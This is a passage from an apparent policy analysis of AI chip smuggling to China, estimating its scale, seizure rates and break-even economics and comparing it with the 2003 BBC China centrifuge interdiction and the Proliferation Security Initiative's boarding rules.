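About two-thirds of the servers the Keelung group allegedly delivered went through Indonesia, so the group was still using Southeast Asia. Japan may have appealed to the group simply because it is close to Taiwan and a common destination for Taiwanese electronics, regardless of what Malaysia was doing.

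Smugglers therefore seem to have added routes rather than moved from one to another. A few seizures can't prove this, because officers find more where they look harder. More seizures in Malaysia could mean that more chips are passing through, or that customs has become better at finding them even as traffic falls.

A smuggling network that moves to another country must find a new company to receive the servers, a new forwarder and somewhere new to store them. This may be why the Malaysian network returned to an airport where customs had already caught it. The American licence rule of November 2026, which added Malaysia and Indonesia but not Japan, gives smugglers a new reason to move.

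## How much is caught, and whether it deters

Judging what the seizures achieve requires knowing how many chips get through, which nobody records. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

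### How Epoch AI reached its range

Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from the Super Micro servers and the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's auditors at first could not find. Epoch AI discounts both cases, assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the Megaspeed chips did. It also assumes that the allegations are about 80% accurate overall.

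The midpoints of those assumptions reduce the 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 150,000. Dividing that by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, gives the total. The total is about 600,000 if they have found a quarter of the smuggling, 1.5 million if they have found a tenth, and about 190,000 if they have found 80%. These rough figures are close to Epoch AI's own result for this side, 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. Most of the width of the range therefore comes from not knowing the detection rate.

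Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its central estimate of about 25% on studies of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). These comparisons are reasonable because chip smuggling also leaves invoices and bank transfers. But a Chinese buyer who uses a small trader in Hong Kong leaves fewer records than a company that cheats on its taxes, so the true rate could well be lower.

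For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each normally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that buyers import without a dealer. The result is 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each. This narrows the range because a very high draw from one is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both rely heavily on press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

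### Other estimates and Nvidia's objection

Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Part of their evidence came from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". According to Epoch AI, the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

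The overlap between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count dealers.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers, it would amount to about 100,000 chips on this one route, at the average price of about $32,000 a chip in Epoch AI's cases. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, since countries differ in how they record goods that only pass through a free trade zone.

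In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put diversion in recent court cases at less than half of one percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The company also said that tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries.

Nvidia's percentage and Epoch AI's estimate are closer than they sound. Half a percent of 20 million chips would be 100,000, and court cases include only detected smuggling. The bigger disagreement is about what to compare the chips with. A small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales can be a large share of China's computing power, because China has so much less. The alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of what China has imported legally or made itself, by Epoch AI's count, so it is hard to defend calling the smuggled chips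 "a drop in the bucket" for China.

Some American officials also disagree with Nvidia. They believe China has already obtained more than 115,000 restricted chips by smuggling, according to Bloomberg reporting in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That number matches the planned capacity of a group of data centres in western China, so it may not come from a count of smuggled chips.

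### Adding up the seizures

The publicly known stops come to about $96 million of hardware. No value is available for the 56 servers seized in Taiwan, but the 74 that got away were worth nearly $40 million, according to a New York Times report in The Business Times, *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. At the same price per server, the seized servers would be worth about $30 million.

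| Case | Hardware stopped | Value | How firm the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, 2025 | Three consignments | about $37 million | $31 million itemised by agents, the rest estimated |
| Florida case, by November 2025 | 130 chips | about $4 million | Estimated; agents may not have seized the goods |
| Keelung, 2026 | 56 servers | about $30 million | Estimated from the delivered servers |
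| Kuala Lumpur airport, June 2026 | 72 servers | about $13 million | Customs valuation |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, October 2026 | 30 servers | about $12 million | Customs valuation |
| **Total** | | **about $96 million** | |

If all of the $50 million that the Justice Department announced in Operation Gatekeeper were hardware, the total would be $109 million. The total includes nothing from Singapore because police there have not reported seizing any servers.

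The interception rate is the value seized divided by the total of the value seized and the value that got through. It depends mostly on what counts as having got through.

| Counted as having got through | Value | Seized | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only shipments that prosecutors say reached China | about $0.9 billion | $96 million | 9% |
| Everything alleged, including all the Super Micro and missing Megaspeed chips | about $5.4 billion | $96 million | 2% |
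| Epoch AI's median estimate to the end of 2025 | about $15 billion | $41 million | 0.3% |

The $5.4 billion consists of about $5 billion from Epoch AI's cases, plus the Earthmade servers and the Keelung deliveries. The last row includes only seizures by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips is valued at the same $32,000 each. By then, agents had stopped about 1,500 H100-equivalents of computing power, or 0.2% of 660,000.

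The 9% is almost certainly too high, because it leaves out all smuggling that has not led to a prosecution. The 2% is too low for the known cases, because it counts unproven allegations as deliveries, but too high for the trade as a whole, because it omits undetected smuggling. The periods also don't match, since most of the alleged flow dates from 2024 and 2025, while more than half of the seizures by value happened in 2026.

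Unannounced seizures would raise all three rates. BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all controlled goods in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and some of these may have involved AI chips. But to catch 10% of a trade that delivered $15 billion, officials would have needed to seize about $1.7 billion. If BIS made 232 seizures in each of two years, they would have had to average $3.6 million of AI chips each. The real interception rate is therefore probably below 2% and very unlikely to be above 10%.

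Officials have done much better against particular networks. They stopped about 43% of the Keelung order and a quarter of the chips in the Florida case. Those percentages come only from networks that somebody found, so they show what enforcement can achieve with good information and should not be applied to the whole trade.

### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys three servers for $500,000 each and can sell them in China for $750,000 each. Selling two recovers the $1.5 million spent on all three, so the smuggler can lose one server in three and still break even.

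More generally, let m be the price in China divided by the delivered cost, meaning everything the smuggler pays to get a server to its buyer. If officials seize a share p of the servers, the smuggler pays for all of them but sells only the fraction 1 − p. The trade breaks even when (1 − p) × m = 1, so the break-even interception rate is:

**p = 1 − 1/m**

At m = 1.5 this is 33%, and at m = 2 it is 50%. Reported prices of eight-chip servers give a rough idea of m. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* cites Financial Times findings that B200 servers sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States in July 2025. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report, compares prices for the newer B300 server in late 2025 and April 2026.

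The figures for late 2026 vary more. Sellers quoted a Washington Post reporter $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, gives a similar Chinese price but a much higher American one.

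| Date and server | Price in China | Price in the US | m | Break-even interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, B200 | $420,000–490,000 | about $280,000–330,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Late 2025, B300 | about $570,000 | about $500,000 | 1.1 | 12% |
| April 2026, B300 | about $1 million | about $550,000 | 1.8 | 45% |
| November 2026, B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6 | 80–83% |
| December 2026, B300 | about $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 | 60–74% |

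The latest prices are uncertain because they are quotes rather than completed sales, and many people advertising servers online may be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. But even at the lowest m for December, officials would have to catch 60% of shipments, many times any plausible estimate of what they catch now.

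The late 2025 price is a separate check on the interception rate. At a markup of about 14%, a smuggler who paid the full American price would break even after losing about one server in eight. Dealers kept selling, so they probably expected to lose fewer than that.

### Costs the formula leaves out

The table understates the delivered cost by using the American price, because a smuggler also pays for freight, repacking, warehouses and front companies. The buyer gets no support from Nvidia, but the price in China already reflects that.

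The formula also leaves out prison and the loss of suppliers. A seized server costs its owner $500,000 once, whereas a front company loses all its future profits if a manufacturer stops selling to it. Suppose these risks add 20% to the cost of each server. At the July 2025 markup, m then falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the break-even interception rate falls from 33% to 20%. Enforcement outside the shipping route can therefore reduce the number of seizures needed to deter smuggling.

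The Standard reports that B300 prices in China nearly doubled after one such prosecution, that of Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026, and that four industry sources told Reuters the charges were followed by a shortage. His arrest may have frightened other insiders, and it did not require agents to catch any servers in transit. But the prosecution alone cannot explain the price rise, because demand was also rising fast. Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu all reported that use of their models had grown six- or sevenfold since December.

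The rising price of old chips suggests a general shortage. Servers with A100s roughly tripled in price to as much as $82,000, while the price of the B300 doubled, according to Financial Times figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The report attributes the increases to both the US crackdown and China's customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved. By November, the new US rule on remote access had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and some presumably turned to the black market.

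Rising prices limit what enforcement can achieve. If officials stop more servers, the remaining ones sell for more, which raises m and gives a smuggler more reason to try again. Enforcement still helps, because a Chinese company that pays $3 million for a server can buy only a third as many as it could at $1 million.

### Comparison with cocaine

A smuggling trade can survive heavy seizures, as cocaine shows. In its *World Drug Report 2025*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that producers made about 3,700 tonnes of pure cocaine in 2023, while authorities reported seizing almost 2,300 tonnes. That is about 61% of production, but the true share is lower because seized cocaine is often diluted. If it were 70% pure on average, authorities would have intercepted about 43%. Production still rose by about a third that year.

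The formula explains how the trade survives such losses. A kilogram of cocaine that costs roughly $2,000 in Colombia can sell for more than $20,000 wholesale in the United States, so m could be as high as ten and the break-even rate as high as 90%. Transport and bribes raise the delivered cost, but even at $5,000, m would be four and the break-even rate 75%, still above the share that authorities seize.

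Research on drug prices is also discouraging. In a 2014 review in the journal *Addiction*, Harold Pollack and Peter Reuter found that prohibition makes drugs much more expensive than in a legal market, but they found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest or seizure increases prices further. The studies they reviewed were few and had serious methodological problems, so they don't rule out some effect.

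Chips are easier to control than cocaine in two respects. A trafficker can replace a seized kilogram for a small part of its selling price, but a chip smuggler has to buy another server for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Farmers can also plant more coca, whereas almost all the most wanted chips come from one designer that could refuse to sell. Losing a third of shipments would have ruined most chip smugglers at 2025 markups, but at the markups reported in late 2026, the economics look more like those of cocaine.

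### The people available to look

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026 and has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would provide $414.2 million. Even the full request is about 3% of the $15 billion worth of chips that may have been smuggled by the end of 2025, and BIS also has to police every other controlled product.

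The request includes 290 new special agents. It would raise the number of export control officers stationed abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. In June 2025 there were 12 such officers, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. If leads are going unread, new agents could produce results faster than new detection technology.

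Officers abroad mostly check goods too late to intercept them. Mondaq reports that BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. There are 12 to 25 of these officers, so each averaged between 65 and 135 checks that year, covering machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips. A thorough check of one large data centre could take an officer a week or more.

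The government prefers to cite its penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq. But the 2025 figure covers all export violations, and $95 million of it came from Cadence Design Systems over software and hardware for designing chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines. That argument may help BIS get its budget, but it also gives the agency a reason to pursue large companies that can pay rather than a shell company with one valuable crate.

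Prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a November 2026 joint statement that Legal 500 summarises. Press investigations in 2024 found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, where selling them is legal. These distributors face little risk of imprisonment in the United States.

The five-year limitation period for export violations also favours smugglers. Investigations have taken up to four years, so the earliest shipments in some schemes may already fall outside it. In February 2026 the head of BIS enforcement, David Peters, urged Congress to extend the period to ten years, Mondaq reports.

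### Gaps in Nvidia's customer checks

A supplier's refusal can keep more chips from smugglers than a raid does. In an earlier case, a seller held back an order of 232 servers worth $62 million, twice the value of the goods in the New Jersey warehouse. In autumn 2026, current and former officials said that Nvidia had missed chances to do the same.

The buyer in the Super Micro case was reportedly a company in Bangkok. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts. Officials said Nvidia should have noticed this, according to Engadget. Daniel Remler, who used to head AI policy at the State Department, said he never got "a straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving Chinese customers. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America,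 not a "red flag".

Nvidia is right that new data-centre companies order chips before their buildings are finished, but asking to see a power contract costs little compared with an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 November that officials should ask whether Nvidia was complicit in smuggling and, if so, who was responsible, according to The Business Times. He presented no finding that it was complicit, and prosecutors have not accused the company of taking part. Nvidia says it takes smuggling allegations seriously and is cooperating with the Megaspeed investigation.

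About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to the New York Times investigation in The Business Times. Shipping records show that Megaspeed received more than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips in the roughly eight months after Nvidia put it on its block list. Megaspeed may have used all of it lawfully in Southeast Asia, but an effective list would have stopped about eight times as much hardware as all known seizures.

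After the newspaper asked about these practices, Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to run software that locates their servers. If the software works, a diverted server could be noticed as missing within days of its expected start date. The software would not locate a boxed server, but officials could look for the rest of the order before it left the warehouse.

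### Barrier, tax or source of information

Seizure has not been a barrier. With an interception rate of 2%, a Chinese buyer who orders 50 servers can expect 49 to arrive.

Losses from seizures have added very little to the price of smuggled chips. A smuggler who loses 2% of shipments has to charge about 2% more to cover the loss, or about $11,000 on a $550,000 server. Even an interception rate of 9% would add only about 10%. The markup in China has often been far larger than that, so most of it must come from other causes, such as strong demand, supplier caution, fear of prosecution and Beijing's own import restrictions.

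Seizure has been most useful as a source of information. The New Jersey case led agents to records of earlier exports, and the first airport seizure in Malaysia may have led customs to the second. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes detection from interception, since catching a repeat smuggler once can reveal many past deliveries. Records of past shipments are most useful to a government trying to limit China's computing power if suppliers and customs officers get the names in them before the next order ships.

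## The BBC China: centrifuge parts seized on the way to Libya, 2003

The best-known seizure of smuggled technology involved nuclear equipment, and the officials who made it knew a great deal about the shipment in advance. In October 2003, the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy stopped the BBC China, a cargo ship on its way to Libya, and removed five containers of parts for gas centrifuges. (The ship belonged to a German company, BBC Chartering and Logistic, and had no connection with the broadcaster.)

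A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to increase its share of uranium-235, which can fuel a reactor or, at high concentrations, a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built up Pakistan's centrifuge programme, ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

### From Malaysia to Taranto

Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced L-2 centrifuges, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, puts the number of parts for such a plant at around a million. Khan's network had to buy or make them in several countries.

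One supplier was Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) explains how the network used it. B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, placed an order for about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) and presented it as work for the petroleum industry. The factory machined the parts from aluminium that no export control covered. A consultant Tahir had sent took back the drawings as soon as a part was finished, and staff said he also erased the copies on the company's computer. The police concluded that Scomi's managers did not know what they were making. Dawn reported that the company said it had believed the parts were for oil and gas customers.

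Scomi sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. US President Bush (2004) said in *Remarks at the National Defense University* that American and British intelligence services followed the fourth consignment to Dubai and watched its transfer to the BBC China. The ship's manifest listed the contents as used machine parts.

Accounts differ on how long the Americans had been watching. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* cites officials who said they discovered the cargo in late September 2003. *From the Shores of Tripoli*, a journal article on the negotiations with Libya, says the Americans had tracked the ship for nearly a year. Both could be true if the intelligence services had long known which ships the network used and learned only in September what this one was carrying.

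The US government then informed Germany and contacted the ship's owner. Officials later called the company "extremely cooperative", according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). The ship changed course soon after leaving the Suez Canal, less than two days from Libya, and a US Navy vessel escorted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where it docked on 4 October. American and Italian officials reportedly gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and US military trucks took these to a guarded warehouse.

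The police listed nine kinds of part from the containers, about 25,400 pieces in total. There were 2,208 each of the casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which suggests that each centrifuge needed one of each. If so, the ship was carrying those parts for about 22% of the centrifuges Libya had ordered. It was not carrying any rotors, the spinning tubes that enrich the uranium, and the IAEA found that Libya had not received any for this order.

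### What the operation depended on

The ship's owner voluntarily diverted it to Taranto, where it came under Italian law, so nobody had to board it by force. To board it on the high seas, the United States would normally have needed the flag state's consent. RUSI calls the ship German-flagged, while other accounts say only that its owner was German. The ship's flag would have mattered if the owner had refused to help, because officials would then have had less than two days to get permission from the right government.

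The most important advantage was information from inside the network. RUSI says Western intelligence had moles there by 2003, which would explain how officials knew the container numbers. Without those numbers, they would have had to search a freighter full of containers, and the captain and the buyer would have wondered about the delay.

This information took years to collect. The American and British agencies had known since about 2000 that Khan was supplying foreign customers, but delayed acting against the network to find out how far it reached. Meanwhile, the first parts for the L-2 order arrived in Libya in December 2002, the month of Scomi's first consignment, and many more had arrived by the end of 2003. If Scomi's first three consignments all went on to Libya, officials stopped one of the four.

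The operation also needed a cooperative shipowner, a German government willing to approach the owner, and a port near the ship's route in a friendly country, in this case Italy, an American ally. If one of the smugglers had owned the ship, it would probably have sailed on to Tripoli. A less friendly country might have asked for proof that the Americans did not want to share.

Finally, the goods had almost no innocent use in Libya, though this was much clearer to people who knew about Khan's network than to anyone looking only at the parts. Malaysian nuclear experts who examined photographs of the parts said they could belong to many kinds of machine, and that they would need to see more of the assembly to be sure of its purpose. Malaysia's police had a motive to stress this, since it helped to clear a Malaysian company, but it is plausible because a casing or a flange is a simple piece of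 aluminium. The shipment was suspicious because it contained thousands of matching pieces, falsely described, and was on its way from Khan's associates to a country with a secret enrichment programme.

### What got through

The intelligence services missed a shipment even though they had moles in the network. The IAEA reported that a container of L-2 parts reached Libya in March 2004, "having escaped the attention" of the authorities that had seized the BBC China's cargo. By then Libya had renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and it told the IAEA about the container, which has since left the country.

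It is unclear how the container travelled. Arms Control Today's *IAEA* (2004) and the Mail & Guardian (2004) say it was on the BBC China and the search in Taranto missed it. A Reuters report in Business Recorder (2004) does not name the ship, but quotes an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation, who said the parts came from Turkey through Dubai.

These accounts are compatible. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the BBC China had also carried a Turkish supplier's consignment, which officials let through. But he described it as castings and a dynamo for a Libyan workshop, so it may not have been the container of L-2 parts. The date is also hard to explain, because a container left on board in Taranto should have reached Libya within days, not five months later, unless someone unloaded it elsewhere and sent it on.

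Tahir also claimed that two weeks after the seizure he had arranged another shipment to Libya, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, which arrived without difficulty. The Royal Malaysia Police cited both claims as reasons to be sceptical about the operation. The claims come from one member of the network, who was under investigation and might have wanted to shift attention to its other suppliers.

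The IAEA's follow-up report of 30 August, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), mentions a consignment of equipment for handling uranium gas that was meant for Libya but never arrived. US officials thought the suppliers of some missing parts might have cheated Libya or taken the goods back, or that another buyer might have them.

If Tahir was telling the truth, losing five containers did not deter the network, and the likely profits help to explain why. Scomi charged about $3.4 million for all four consignments, while American officials valued the seized cargo alone at tens of millions of dollars. If Libya was paying $20 million for that cargo, the price was about six times the cost, even counting Scomi's entire bill as the cost of this one cargo. By the formula in the previous section, the break-even interception rate would be about 83%. This estimate leaves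 out payments to agents and shippers, and the officials may have exaggerated the cargo's value, but the network could probably have lost many more containers and still made a profit. It collapsed because governments exposed it and Pakistan stopped Khan.

### Was it a PSI operation?

The Bush administration launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, a little over four months before the seizure. The administration soon claimed the BBC China as a PSI success. A State Department spokesman made the claim when the news came out, according to VOA's *US Says Libyan-Bound Nuclear Equipment Seized* (2003). John Bolton, then the department's senior arms control official, and Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, repeated it in 2004. Robert Joseph, one of the PSI's architects, implied it again four years later, according to *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*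 (Boese, 2008).

John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation in 2003, disagreed. He described the operation as "separate" from the PSI and said it came out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network, according to *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005). A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was in the spirit of the PSI but not a PSI operation.

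On 27 May 2005 Rice called the seizure "a very important success" of the PSI, and wrongly said that the cargo came from North Korea. Four days later she said only that the PSI had provided a "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had contributed and that the PSI had been at an early stage.

Wolf's account is more convincing. He was responsible for nonproliferation at the time, the foreign official independently supported him, and surveillance of Khan's network began years before the PSI existed. The PSI has no staff or ships of its own and gives its members no new legal powers. Germany had also stopped weapons-related shipments before joining it. The administration had a new policy to promote and few other successes it could discuss in public.

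The PSI may still have helped a little. Germany and Italy were both founding members, and recent meetings could have made their officials quicker to agree. Stephen Rademaker, another State Department official, argued in 2005 that it was impossible to say whether a particular seizure belonged to the PSI, since the initiative existed to make such cooperation easier. In 2008 a US official counted as a success any case in which "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". That definition includes the BBC China seizure, but it would include it even if the PSI had made no difference.

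Anyone proposing a similar initiative for AI chips should therefore be careful about citing this case as support. An agreement to cooperate might lead a government to open its port, but officials would still need to know which containers to unload.

### Did the seizure make Libya disarm?

Libya announced on 19 December 2003, eleven weeks after the ship docked in Taranto, that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction. Bolton said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role". But secret talks with the United States and Britain had already begun in the spring, so the seizure cannot have been Libya's reason for starting to negotiate. HeraldNet dates the start of the talks to six months before the seizure. Salama's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* gives a consistent timeline, with nine months of negotiations before the announcement.

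The seizure could have given Libya a reason to conclude the talks. *From the Shores of Tripoli* describes a lull in them by October. Libya had agreed in principle to let American and British experts visit suspected sites, but it had not set a date or admitted to having banned weapons. The experts were in Libya within two weeks of the seizure. RUSI explains that the containers let the American and British governments prove how much they knew without exposing some of their sources. Until then, Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, might have hoped to improve relations with the West while keeping the nuclear programme hidden.

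William Tobey, who worked on the case at the White House, gives more credit to intelligence as a whole than to the seizure. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), he argues that such intelligence persuaded the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed against opponents who seemed to know everything. Ray Takeyh, an expert on the region, instead emphasises containment, sanctions and diplomacy. Gaddafi had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely because Libya's economy needed foreign investment. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 may also have worried him.

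The programme was also easier to give up than the size of the order suggests. Inspectors found the L-2 parts in Libya still in unopened boxes, and the parts could not be assembled into working centrifuges because the rotors were missing. Gaddafi was giving up an expensive project that was far from producing a bomb for a chance to end American sanctions.

Libya set a date for the visit soon after the seizure, following months of delay, which is strong evidence that the seizure sped up the visit. The timing is weaker evidence that the seizure caused the decision to disarm, because sanctions and economic need had been pushing Libya towards a settlement for years. Without the seizure, the talks might have reached the same result later, or a less complete one in which Libya kept its centrifuges secret. The State Department's spokesman said one could argue that the seizure had caused Libya's decision,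 but that a definitive conclusion was hard to reach.

### How centrifuge parts differ from chips

Centrifuge parts are rare and very few governments want them in secret, so one seizure can remove a large part of a country's supply, as the seizure of the 2,208 casings did. The known chip seizures have stopped only a tiny share of the trade. A centrifuge also needs all its parts, and an enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, so a missing batch can delay the use of everything that has already arrived. A smuggled server with eight chips, however, works without the rest of the order. Stopping one shipment in four might delay an enrichment plant for years, but a chip buyer would still have three-quarters of the computing power.

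Chips are easier to recognise than centrifuge parts once someone opens the box. An officer can read the maker's name and model number on a server unless smugglers have covered the labels, whereas nuclear experts could not identify Scomi's parts from photographs. But it is harder to tell whether a chip shipment is illegal, because a server on its way to Malaysia is usually a normal purchase, while thousands of centrifuge casings bound for Libya were suspicious regardless of who had signed the papers.

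Because the centrifuge parts travelled by sea, officials in 2003 had roughly a week between learning about the cargo and the ship's arrival in Taranto. They used that time to get help from Germany, the ship's owner and Italy. Smugglers probably send most AI chips by air, and a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong takes about four hours. Diverting an aircraft at short notice would also disrupt other customers' freight, and perhaps passengers. Officials would therefore usually have to stop the chips before take-off, or have an arrangement ready with the country where the plane lands.

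The number of sellers is the main reason the methods of 2003 would work less well against chip smuggling. The IAEA found that Khan's network had arranged the production and delivery of parts for all 10,000 centrifuges, so a few informants could reveal much of Libya's supply, though not all of it, as the missed container shows. Twenty years later, RUSI wrote that no comparable network had appeared. The chip trade has many independent sellers. An informant in one may know nothing about the others, and if that seller closes, its customers can buy from another.

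AI chips, however, are much harder to make than centrifuge parts. A 30-person machine shop could make centrifuge casings from ordinary aluminium, so Khan's associates could have looked for another shop after Scomi. No smuggler can make an H100, so investigators could use Nvidia's sales records to find suspicious buyers across many separate networks, much as informants exposed Khan's network.

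## The Proliferation Security Initiative and the law of boarding

The BBC China's owner sent the ship to an Italian port, so nobody had to decide whether the US Navy could board it at sea and take the cargo. The United States had faced that question ten months earlier over a ship called the So San, and had to let the cargo go.

### The So San

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped the So San, a freighter carrying North Korean cargo, in the Arabian Sea. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström 2005) states that Cambodia had registered the ship but that accounts differ on whether it was flying a Cambodian flag. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 Scud missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, an ingredient of rocket fuel. Spain handed the ship over to the United States, which began escorting it to the American base on Diego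 Garcia.

Yemen then protested that it had bought the missiles and wanted them back. On 11 December the United States released the ship with its cargo. A White House spokesman said that there was authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment", because no rule of international law prohibited Yemen from accepting North Korean missiles. This puzzled the Spanish authorities, who apparently thought that leaving the missiles off the cargo manifest justified holding the ship. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded compensation.

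The right to board a ship does not include the right to seize its cargo. A navy may board a ship that shows no flag to find out which country it belongs to, but it can seize the cargo only if a law makes that cargo illegal. Hiding the missiles under cement did not make Yemen's purchase of them illegal.

The release was awkward for Washington because a strategy it had published the day before called interdiction a critical part of its policy on weapons of mass destruction. On 31 May 2003 President Bush announced the PSI in Krakow, saying that governments needed "the means and authority to seize" such weapons in transit. He promised new agreements on searching ships and planes.

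### What participants promise

Eleven countries worked out the details over the following months and adopted the PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris that September. It is a political commitment and does not bind anyone in law. States that endorse it promise to:

- share information about suspicious shipments quickly
- refuse to carry weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or related materials to states or groups "of proliferation concern"
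- board and search suspect ships that fly their own flag, including when another state asks and shows good cause
- "seriously consider" letting other states board those ships
- stop suspect ships in their own ports and waters
- make suspect aircraft in their airspace land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance
- inspect suspect cargo that passes through their ports and airports, and seize it if it proves to be what they feared.

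All of this applies only as far as national and international law allow. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that the initiative relies on powers that states already have. The Statement would therefore not have solved the problem of the So San. The UN Security Council solved it in 2006 by banning North Korea from exporting missiles, so an officer who found the same cargo today would have a legal basis for seizing it.

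By December 2025, 116 states had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), according to the *APER Joint Statement* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The PSI's *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes several places that matter for AI chips: Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. China, India, Indonesia, Taiwan and Russia are not on it, although Ahlström reports that Russia joined the PSI's core group in 2004.

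China says it has stayed out because participants might stop ships in ways that international law does not authorise. Boese reports that India and Pakistan have also questioned the PSI's legality. Participants promise in the Statement to stay within the law, which answers part of this objection, but China could reasonably doubt how they would interpret that promise in an urgent case. China probably has practical reasons as well. North Korea, one of the PSI's main targets, is its neighbour and depends on trade with it, and Chinese companies have supplied some of the goods that participants want to stop.

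### Permission to board

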